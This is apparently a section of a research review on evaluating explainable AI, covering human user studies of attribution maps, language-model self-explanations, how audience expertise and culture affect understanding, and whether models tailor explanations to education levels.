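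*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that 128 of 18,254 explainable AI papers, or 0.7%, had evaluated their method with people. The researchers worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research publications, for titles and abstracts containing "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". Of the 18,254 papers this returned, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user test", "human evaluation" or "end-user feedback". The researchers read these 253 to identify the 128.

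That percentage is almost certainly too low, because the list of phrases doesn't include "user study" or "participants". For example, the search would miss *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which analysed experiments with 285 people, because none of the required phrases appears in its title or abstract. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. However, they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested on users.

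By either count, most papers include no evidence from people, and some of the rest include only weak evidence. Thirteen of the 128 studies didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which at best measures whether they felt they understood it.

### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the main early experiment on whether the scores predict understanding. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants had to predict an image classifier's answers, including its wrong ones. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw attribution maps, which highlight influential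 parts of an image, while studying. Nobody saw a map during the tests, so the maps couldn't give the answers away.

The usefulness of a method after K examples is a ratio:

Utility-K = accuracy of people who studied with explanations / accuracy of people who studied without them

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility score combines the three rounds, and here it is the average of the three ratios. On a task with huskies and wolves, people who had studied maps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers in the three rounds. People who had studied without maps predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. Grad-CAM's Utility is therefore 1.34.

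| Attribution method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| A map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal, which is a flaw that maps can reveal. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly there. The leaves came from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with those. No method helped significantly with the foxes, where the classifier often confused two species. Grad-CAM's 0.90 therefore isn't good evidence that its maps did harm, but it helped significantly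 only with the huskies.

Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with Deletion, a common faithfulness score that removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Faithfulness did not explain why the maps failed on the foxes. On the other two tasks, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. With six methods and three tasks, this is weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' suspicion that pursuing faithfulness makes explanations less useful. It is better evidence that a developer can't choose the most useful method by its faithfulness score.

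They attribute the fox result to the map showing only where to look. If it highlights the ears of both species, the reader still has to work out what about the ears matters. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, but they looked for this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. Other explanations can also show which feature matters without showing how. For example, a long bar for debt on a credit chart doesn't show how much debt is too much.

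### Changing only the correctness

Attribution methods also differ in how detailed or cluttered their maps look, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by making their own explanations. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of wavy curves and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The researchers had added a peak or a valley somewhere in each curve, and the AI labelled it A for a peak or B for a valley. Other random ups and downs made the added peak or valley hard to spot.

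A heatmap was meant to highlight the part of the curve that decided the label. For some participants, the highlighting covered exactly the right place, apart from some visual noise. For others, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more. Guessing would get half right.

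| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The correctness of explanations affected people's accuracy, but not proportionally. Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but hardly changed between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. A developer who raises a method's correctness from 85% to 100% therefore can't tell from this study whether anyone would benefit.

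The 51 people who were given fully correct heatmaps predicted 69% of the labels on average, but few of them scored close to that. 23 predicted at least 80%, while many of the rest did little better than guessing. Only 12 of the 23 could name the rule. People who saw explanations with the same faithfulness score therefore reached very different levels of understanding, even in a task designed so that prior knowledge wouldn't help.

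Asking people whether they understood would not have revealed this. In the group with the least correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's accuracy was barely above chance. Self-ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

Computed scores don't reliably predict people's ratings either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven standard metrics, such as how many features the explanation changes and how far it moves from the original case. The correlations were generally weak and varied with the data set, and combining several metrics didn't reliably improve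 the predictions.

This study measured perceived quality and did not test understanding. Most of the average ratings were within about 0.2 of 2.1 on a four-point scale, which left little variation for the metrics to predict. With only 25 or 30 explanations per data set, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, so it might have missed a metric that tracked people's opinions only moderately well.

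### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

Colin and colleagues tested understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, as did Baer and colleagues. A loan officer instead has to decide whether to follow the model. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two kinds of task using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

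In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Most (62%) said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates, and 58% trusted it more.

In the other experiment, people judged the meals themselves. Those with no AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only its recommendations 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. Among the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more, so the preference had reversed. Yet when the AI was wrong, people judged 63% of the meals correctly with the similar plates, the explanation they liked less, and only 48% with the ingredients.

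This advantage did not show up at all in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting what an AI will do forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had.

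The experiments compared only two kinds of explanation, on a subject most people know something about, but they show that a test of one ability can't automatically replace a test of another. Someone who can predict a credit model's scores may not notice when a score is wrong, and loan officers surveyed about their preferences may choose the explanation that hides the model's mistakes.

### When language models explain their own answers

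Researchers increasingly score self-explanations by simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (February 2026) reported the largest positive result of this kind in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven data sets. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. An observer then predicted the model's answer for another patient who differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

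Every model's explanations made the observers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. This was 11% to 37% of the improvement that was still possible, calculated using the formula Pres and colleagues used for Self-CTRL. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

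Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict related cases. This is a looser standard than requiring the explanation to reflect what the model did, as one of their tests shows. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced gains of 30% to 36%, and the substitutes 28% to 33%. The small advantage suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves, but most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply without knowing how the first had reached its answer.

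The observers were five language models, so the study doesn't show how much a person would gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested a similar question with both people and models. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they also saw its explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 5% of the possible improvement. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

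Language models acting as observers in the same task gained far more, about 15 percentage points on average for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The human study is small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A better explainer might help people more, but these results give no reason to assume that people benefit as much as language models do.

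Language models can also score well as observers for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked them to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. On several data sets, the observers matched the classifier more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the category names. The researchers had chosen the test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means an observer who always gave the true answer would have scored only 50%. The observers evidently shared some of the classifier's mistakes, and giving them explanations improved their scores little.

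Hiding the category names created another problem, because an observer that sees only labels such as "Class 0" has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only named the category behind each label. It beat every real method they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by subtracting what observers can predict without an explanation. Others are more confident about using a model in place of a person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained model's simulatability score to approximate how useful explanations are to humans, because earlier work had established a positive correlation between the two. Hong and Roth's results suggest that researchers need to recheck this correlation for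 each kind of explanation and each audience.

### What computed scores are good for

Computed scores are still useful. A program can check every explanation a bank sends out and repeat the check whenever the model changes, which no panel of readers could do. More importantly, people often can't tell when an explanation is unfaithful.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 participants guessed the ages of faces in photographs with the help of a model's prediction. People who saw only the prediction were off by 8.4 years on average. Others also saw an attribution map, and their average error was 8.0 years with a proper map, 8.5 with a map from a different, flawed model, and 8.7 with a random map that mostly highlighted the background. None of these differences was significant. Asked how understandable and reasonable the explanations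 were, people gave the proper maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. A computed check could have rejected the random maps before anyone saw them.

Baer and colleagues' results also support the view that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, at least for their task. When heatmaps were 70% correct or less, nobody predicted more than 75% of the labels correctly, though smaller inaccuracies may do no harm. Even with perfect heatmaps, more than half of the readers predicted fewer than 80% correctly.

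Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend formal tests more strongly. They argue that human judgement alone can't validate an explanation, because experts may reject a correct explanation that describes a pattern they don't know, or accept a wrong one that sounds familiar. They want researchers to define what counts as correct for each purpose, then test methods on artificial data where the right answer is known.

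They are just as critical of the usual faithfulness scores. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, which also rises with age, but the disease is equally common at all ages. A good diagnostic model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Removing age from the data makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that gives age a large weight will score well on a test like Deletion. A doctor who concludes from it that older patients are more likely to have the disease will still be wrong. The weight correctly shows that the model needs age, but the doctor wanted to know how age relates to the disease.

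Haufe and colleagues therefore want the work to start with what each group of recipients needs to know, and they doubt that one explanation can serve a regulator, a doctor and a developer. They argue convincingly against relying on human judgement to decide whether an explanation is correct. They also cite experiments in which explanations failed to improve people's performance as a sign that human biases interfere with objective evaluation. But an experiment that tests whether people understand an explanation needs to detect such failures.

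Testing explanations on people can be inexpensive, which weakens the cost argument for skipping human tests. Colin and colleagues put the price at about 50 dollars for one method on one task, using crowd workers who were paid for a few minutes each. Doctors or loan officers would cost much more, which is a good reason to check faithfulness first, as Bove and colleagues recommend, and then have the intended users test the methods that pass.

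## Do different groups of people take the same thing from the same explanation?

Researchers can show the same explanation to people who differ in expertise, age, personality or background to find out whether an average score hides differences between groups. However, many such studies measured trust or preference, not understanding.

### What experts and laypeople base their trust on

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend a series of image classifiers. The study measured trust, not understanding. The researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate, then explained how it had classified one image by showing them a highlighted region and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. The region was either the one an expert would look at or an irrelevant one, and the score was either very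 high or very low. Participants answered on a five-step scale from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (2).

Some of the images were chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or a collapsed lung, which doctors can tell apart and students generally can't. Others showed male and female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught only the students to tell the butterflies apart, so the doctors were the laypeople for this task.

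The table shows how much average trust rose when the region was right instead of wrong, and when the faithfulness score was high instead of low. The two figures in each cell are the effect of the region with a high score and then with a low one, or the effect of the score with the right region and then with the wrong one.

| Images and participants | Right region instead of wrong | High score instead of low |
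|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors (experts) | 1.81 and 1.11 | 0.82 and 0.11 |
| X-rays, students (laypeople) | 0.23 and 0 | 0.32 and 0.09 |
| Butterflies, students (experts) | 1.50 and 1.05 | 0.50 and 0.05 |
| Butterflies, doctors (laypeople) | −0.10 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.80 |

The experts clearly relied on the region, since all four of their figures for it were statistically significant. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the laypeople's four figures for the score was significant (the 0.80), and the students who judged X-rays hardly responded to anything.

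In a third task, the researchers taught both groups to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys. Both groups then relied on the region, which raised their trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points. The doctors had ignored the region when they judged the sex of butterflies, so people's use of it apparently depended on whether they knew what to look for in that task, not on their profession.

Han and colleagues call the experts' habit a cognitive bias. When the faithfulness score is 0.05, the highlighted region reveals almost nothing about how the model works, so a doctor has no reason to find it reassuring. But a layperson who rejects a model because of a low score isn't reasoning well either, because the low score shows only that the explanation is bad, and the model is still 97% accurate.

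The doctors may also have paid some attention to faithfulness. When the region was right, a high score raised their trust by 0.82 points, which was not quite significant after correction for 36 tests.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how to read the chart

In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) trained a model to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, then interviewed 39 people as they looked at the same slides about it. The slides contained feature attributions, if-then rules, counterfactuals and ordinary statistics. Thirteen participants were mushroom experts, and the others were students, some from IT and some from the humanities and social sciences. Participants thought aloud as they worked out what they could learn from each slide about recognising edible mushrooms.

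The students had no other source of knowledge about the model, and they mostly found the slides insufficient. The experts compared the slides with what they already knew. All the experts pointed out that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and many speculated about how the model might be identifying species or what data it lacked. Sometimes they talked about the biology of fungi instead of interpreting a slide, some because they couldn't read the chart and others because they thought its data were useless for identifying a species.

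The experts also felt overwhelmed more often than the students, so their knowledge of mushrooms evidently didn't make the charts easy to read. A loan officer with twenty years of experience in lending could also struggle with attribution charts if they had never used one. Bobek and colleagues counted how often topics came up in the interviews but did not score answers, so their results show how the groups used the slides, not which group understood more. They also interviewed the experts by video call and the students in person, which may account for some of the differences.

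Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, studied the effect of training in AI. They recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 crowd workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots moved identically, but the words or numbers that accompanied their actions differed:

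- The first robot came with reasons for each action, in ordinary language.
- The second came with a bare announcement, such as "I will move right".
- The third came with the numbers that the program used to choose an action, without labels to show which number belonged to which action.

Participants ranked the robots by how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. These rankings measure preference and perceived understanding. The groups didn't differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons. The crowd workers had about twice the AI students' odds of giving a higher rank to the announcing robot, and the AI students had about twice the crowd workers' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot with numbers.

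The AI students also ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions, while the crowd workers had no clear preference. Nobody could have worked out from the unlabelled numbers why the robot moved as it did. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, the AI students more so. Training in AI may therefore make people more confident in technical-looking explanations they can't use. The groups were similar in age and level of education, but students at a research university probably differ from crowd workers in ways besides AI training.

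### When guidance helps novices and hinders people who know more

Education researchers have tested how prior knowledge affects what people learn. Typically, novices learn more from detailed guidance, and people who already know the basics learn more with less of it. This is an example of the expertise reversal effect, which the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* defines as a change in which teaching method, out of two, works better as learners' expertise changes.

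The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few new things at once. Some of the effort of learning comes from the difficulty of the material, and some is needless effort caused by how the material is presented. A lesson on compound interest might define "principal" and "rate" and then work through an example line by line. This guidance saves a novice the needless effort of working out alone how the ideas fit together. An accountant already has that knowledge in long-term memory, so the same guidance adds needless effort, because they have to read it, match it to what they know and look for anything new.

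This can't be the whole explanation, because experts' stored knowledge also frees up working memory, which should help them cope with some redundancy. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers, adds a motivational reason. Support can make novices feel more competent but can make people who don't need it feel bored and constrained.

The article also reports a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025), which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support, by 0.428. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be about 5 points and 4 points.

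In a class with equal numbers of both groups, the overall average would rise by only about 0.4 points. A researcher who recorded only that average would conclude that the extra support made almost no difference, although it had a medium-sized effect on each half of the class.

According to Learning & the Brain, the effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies involved primary schools. Prior knowledge and support also vary by degree, so the figures don't show exactly when guidance starts to hinder someone.

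The Chartered College of Teaching also warns that "expertise" in this research means knowledge of a narrow task, not professional standing. A senior loan officer may well be a novice at reading attribution charts. Experienced people also don't do better on every measure. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) notes that medical students sometimes recall specific cases better than seasoned doctors. A test of how well people recall the details of an explanation might therefore rank a student above a doctor who had understood it better.

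The experiments in the meta-analysis were about learning a subject, so they apply most directly to explanations of the world, such as a language model's account of compound interest. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) found something similar to the effect on novices for explanations of a model's behaviour. In the study, 128 people saw seven charts, including one about credit risk, with and without a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol that described what each chart showed and how to read it. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of AI explanations gained the most.

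Truss and colleagues did not test whether people understood the models better, and some of the gain in trust may have had little to do with understanding. For example, the text beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could impress someone who didn't understand how the model worked.

### Age, personality and experience with AI

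If prior knowledge matters, other personal characteristics might too. Some researchers hope to adapt explanations to them. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested whether these characteristics matter and found little support for the idea. Their 149 participants came from mainly English-speaking countries and didn't need to know anything about AI. They spent up to 20 minutes checking whether a classifier had correctly labelled online comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten most influential words and a bar chart showed their weights.

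Participants then took a twelve-question test, worth 15 points, on the interface, the weights and how the system made predictions. They also rated their trust in the system and how well they thought they had understood it. Nimmo and colleagues compared these results with participants' age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits.

Of the eight characteristics, only age and openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas) were linked to actual understanding. People scored about 1.7 points lower on average than those 30 years younger, and about half a point lower for each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale. Together, the eight characteristics explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores, and none clearly predicted trust. Perceived understanding was almost completely unrelated to actual understanding, with a correlation of 0.01.

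Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they ask whether personalised explanations are a "rabbit hole". Their result should be taken seriously because they tested understanding directly, and on more people than most studies that compare groups. But they tested 32 pairings of a characteristic with an outcome, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the link with age, but it could explain the weaker link with openness. The researchers also suspect that their short questionnaire measured openness badly.

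These findings conflict less with the research on expertise than they seem to. On a scale from 0 to 10, no participant rated their experience with AI above 6, and about 95% rated it from 1 to 4. A study with so few experienced people can't show much about the difference between novices and experts. If we extrapolate from the study's estimate and margin of error, a person five steps higher on the scale might score anywhere from 2.9 points lower to 1.6 points higher.

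Knowledge of the subject hardly varied either, because anyone fluent in English can recognise an insult. In one of the comments, LIME gave one swear word a weight of 0.829 and no other word more than 0.030, so an expert would see little that a novice would miss. The sample was also too small to detect small effects reliably, though it was large enough for medium-sized ones.

The study is also limited in what it can show about personalisation because everybody saw the same kind of explanation. Nimmo and colleagues could find out who scored higher with it, but not who would have done better with a different kind. Suppose younger and older people both average 10 points with a bar chart, but with a written explanation the younger people would average 8 and the older people 13. Age would then appear not to matter in a study that used only bar charts, even though the two groups do better with different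 explanations. Conversely, one group may score lower than another with every kind of explanation, and yet both may do best with the same kind.

Nimmo and colleagues recommend that researchers first study the larger and more obvious differences between audiences, such as those between data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

### The same kind of person in a different situation

A person's situation may affect what they want from an explanation more than their personality does. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, randomly assigned 698 adults in the United States to one of six imagined situations, which included a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. Each participant ranked six explanations of the same decision:

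- a complete list of the reasons
- a counterfactual
- a comparison with someone who had the opposite outcome
- a comparison with the person's own past, when the outcome had been different
- a brief comparison with someone who had the same outcome
- a thorough comparison with someone who had the same outcome

Overall, people ranked the complete list highest for detail, usefulness, trust, perceived understanding and general preference, even though they found it harder to pick out the important information in it than in four of the other explanations. But for the refused loan, they preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with someone who got the loan. Differences between the participants are unlikely to explain this change in preference, because the researchers assigned the situations at random. The change also fits van Fraassen's analysis of why-questions, since a refused applicant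 would want to know why the loan was refused rather than approved.

The links with individual traits were mostly weak and indirect. For example, more educated people found the complete list somewhat more understandable, and people who described their decision-making as rational were slightly more motivated to look into the decision (a standardised coefficient of 0.07, where 0 means no link and 1 would normally be a perfect one). In written comments, however, 14 people disliked being compared with other people, while 17 liked being compared with people who were typical or similar to them.

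The comments about loans suggest that laypeople can also judge an explanation by what they already believe. Many participants saw income or employment as the obvious reason for a refusal and preferred the explanations that mentioned it. They made such comments less often about medical diagnoses. In Han and colleagues' experiment, only the people with expert knowledge clearly judged explanations this way, but almost every adult has some idea of what gets a loan approved. An applicant might therefore accept an unfaithful explanation because it agrees with that idea.

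Ahn and Alikhani acknowledge that they measured perceived rather than actual understanding. The explanations also mentioned different facts in each situation, so some people may have been reacting to those facts rather than to the type of explanation.

### Explanations across cultures

All the participants in the studies by Ehsan and by Ahn lived in the United States, and such samples are common. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman reviewed 206 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. Ninety-nine of them did not report which countries or regions their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12% of the world's population.

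Of those 87 studies, 63 nevertheless drew conclusions about users or people in general. So did five of the nine studies that tested only people from other parts of the world. Of all 206 studies, only 13 showed any awareness that cultural differences might limit their results.

Peters and Carman applied a strict standard that counted even a single unqualified sentence, such as "users prefer X", as a generalisation. Many researchers may write this way as shorthand, without believing that their results hold everywhere, but the habit affects which claims other researchers repeat. Peters and Carman include among their over-general statements Miller's claim that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. Ahn and Alikhani's American participants mostly preferred a complete explanation, so the claim may be too broad even for one Western country. The comparison is loose, though, because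 a full list of reasons in a short scenario is far from the complete cause of a decision.

Generalising from a Western sample is a mistake only if people elsewhere need different explanations. Peters and Carman base their case for such a difference on psychological studies of how people explain one another's behaviour. Participants in the United States mainly mentioned internal causes, such as a person's character, beliefs or attitudes. Participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned external causes, such as social norms, economic circumstances or the difficulty of a task. For example, the first group might explain a bank robbery by the robber's greed, and the second by his poverty.

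Peters and Carman think most explanations of AI systems resemble the internal kind, because they describe factors inside the model and often use words such as "thinks" or "knows". In their review, 183 studies tested explanations of this kind, and only seven considered external ones, based on things like social rules or context. None compared how people respond to the two. In one of their examples, a learning app tells a student that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. In an external version, the app would tell the student that the exercise had suited most other users at that level.

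This makes a cultural difference plausible, but the argument has two weak points. People who explain a robbery by the robber's circumstances may not want the same kind of explanation from software. It is also unclear whether a typical feature attribution counts as internal, since a bank's chart shows the applicant's debts and missed payments, which are circumstances. Peters and Carman accept that they lack the data to tell whether people from different cultures would respond differently. They also warn against treating whole countries as uniform.

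### Which differences are well supported

The best evidence is that prior knowledge of the subject matters. Dozens of experiments tested what people had learned, and the better teaching method depended on how much they already knew. There is also reasonable evidence that experts trust a model more when its explanation agrees with their own knowledge, though it comes from a small study with invented explanations. Training in AI seems to affect which explanations people prefer, but the study behind this finding didn't test whether training helps people understand the same explanation better. The link between age and understanding is modest and was found in only one task, and the evidence for adapting explanations to personality is weak. Cultural differences are plausible, but the psychological evidence for them comes from explanations of human behaviour rather than of AI systems.

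## Can language models write for the audience they are given?

If the best way to explain something depends on what people already know, it makes sense to write more than one version. That used to take a lot of work, but now anyone can ask a language model to explain compound interest to a child and then to an accountant. Researchers have tested whether the results suit their intended readers, mostly with explanations of subjects other than the model's own behaviour.

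### The same question at three levels of education

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, for adults whose highest level of education was elementary school, high school or a graduate degree. They took 400 questions from a collection of 13,392 and showed the answers one at a time to raters acting as teachers. Three raters judged which education level each answer suited, and the majority decided.

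The raters agreed with the intended level for only about half of the answers, compared with the third expected from guessing. They judged most of the answers to be high-school material, whatever the intended level. For example, GPT-4's graduate-level answer about sweating mentioned the hypothalamus and homeostasis, but raters thought it had too little detail for a graduate. Its high-school answer about why the brain is folded used "sulci" and "gyri", and raters took it for graduate material.

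For 40 of the questions, Joshi and colleagues also collected texts from the web. They looked for elementary-level texts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, high-school texts on blogs and pages for laypeople, and graduate texts in research papers. Raters placed 79% of these at the intended level. Even with only 120 web texts, such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison favours the web. Forum posts and journal articles differ in style as well as difficulty, so raters may have partly relied on recognising the type of source. Two researchers also searched independently and then chose the better text together, whereas GPT-4 had one attempt.

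A second study tested whether people learned anything from the answers. The readers were adults with no formal qualifications, adults with a high-school education, and graduates in physics or psychology. An answer counted as informative if the reader said it introduced a new concept that connected with something they already knew. Each reader started with an answer at a random level. If it contained nothing new to them, they got the next level up, and if they couldn't connect the new concept to anything, they got the next level down.

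Physics graduates found an informative answer at their own level in only 19% of cases. Across all groups, GPT-4's answers were informative about a fifth less often than the web texts. The study used only GPT-4 answers that raters had already placed at the intended level, so a text can seem right for a graduate without telling a graduate anything new.

The 19% figure also reflects the choice of questions. Joshi and colleagues had removed any question that crowd workers thought they couldn't answer, such as why DNA strands run in a particular direction. A physicist may have nothing left to learn about some of the remaining questions, such as "Why do we have day and night?" The prompt for graduates also described a reader who would use the answer to check facts and perhaps to teach a class, which is different from learning something new. But the web texts did better on the same questions, so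 some improvement was possible.

Joshi and colleagues used education as a stand-in for knowledge, although a gardener who left school early may know more about leaves than a physicist. Readers judged for themselves whether they had learned something, so the study measured perceived understanding. The prompts were short instructions without examples, and the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

### What a readability formula measures

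Joshi and colleagues also scored the answers to all 13,392 questions with readability formulas, which estimate how difficult a text is from features that a program can count. One of them is Flesch Reading Ease, on which a higher score means an easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

By convention, text scoring 60 to 70 suits American eighth or ninth graders, 50 to 60 suits tenth to twelfth graders, 30 to 50 suits college students, and 10 to 30 suits college graduates. GPT-4's average scores follow.

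| Intended reader | Science and engineering questions | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 60.6 | 47.9 | 53.8 |
| High school | 53.3 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Graduate school | 42.9 | 27.6 | 34.7 |
| No reader specified | 49.4 | 33.7 | 41.0 |

The average scores fall as the intended level rises, and statistical tests confirmed this order. But across all questions, the average score for elementary answers suits students in the last years of high school, and the averages for high-school and graduate answers both suit college students. Joshi and colleagues call this "interpretation collapse".

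Some of the collapse comes from mixing subjects. On science and engineering questions alone, the three averages fall into three different bands, though the elementary answers are still too hard. GPT-4's graduate answers on these subjects even score as easier than its high-school answers on other subjects. Individual scores also vary widely. If they follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a random elementary answer would score as easier than a random high-school answer only about two times in three, so a rater who sees only one of them would have little evidence of which audience it was written for.

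A formula can also detect a change that no reader would notice. GPT-4's elementary and high-school answers differ by 8.3 points on average. Replacing "start" with "begin" or "too" with "also" ten times in a hundred words adds ten syllables and lowers the score by 8.5 points, but makes the text no harder. Conversely, "A gauge field has spin one" scores 116, beyond the easiest band, because every word has one syllable, though few adults could say what it means. With more than 13,000 questions, even a tiny average difference will be statistically significant.

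*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a study of occupational bias, uses a related formula, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which converts the same two ratios into a school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A passage of 100 words, 150 syllables and five sentences has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.9. Splitting each sentence in two lowers the grade to 6.0, although the content stays the same.

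Joshi and colleagues found that the length of an answer tracked raters' judgements better than any formula did. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), the association was 0.51 for reading time (calculated from the number of characters) and 0.43 for Reading Ease. Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding LLM-Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries*, also found that automatic scores don't always agree with human judgements.

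### Five versions of one answer

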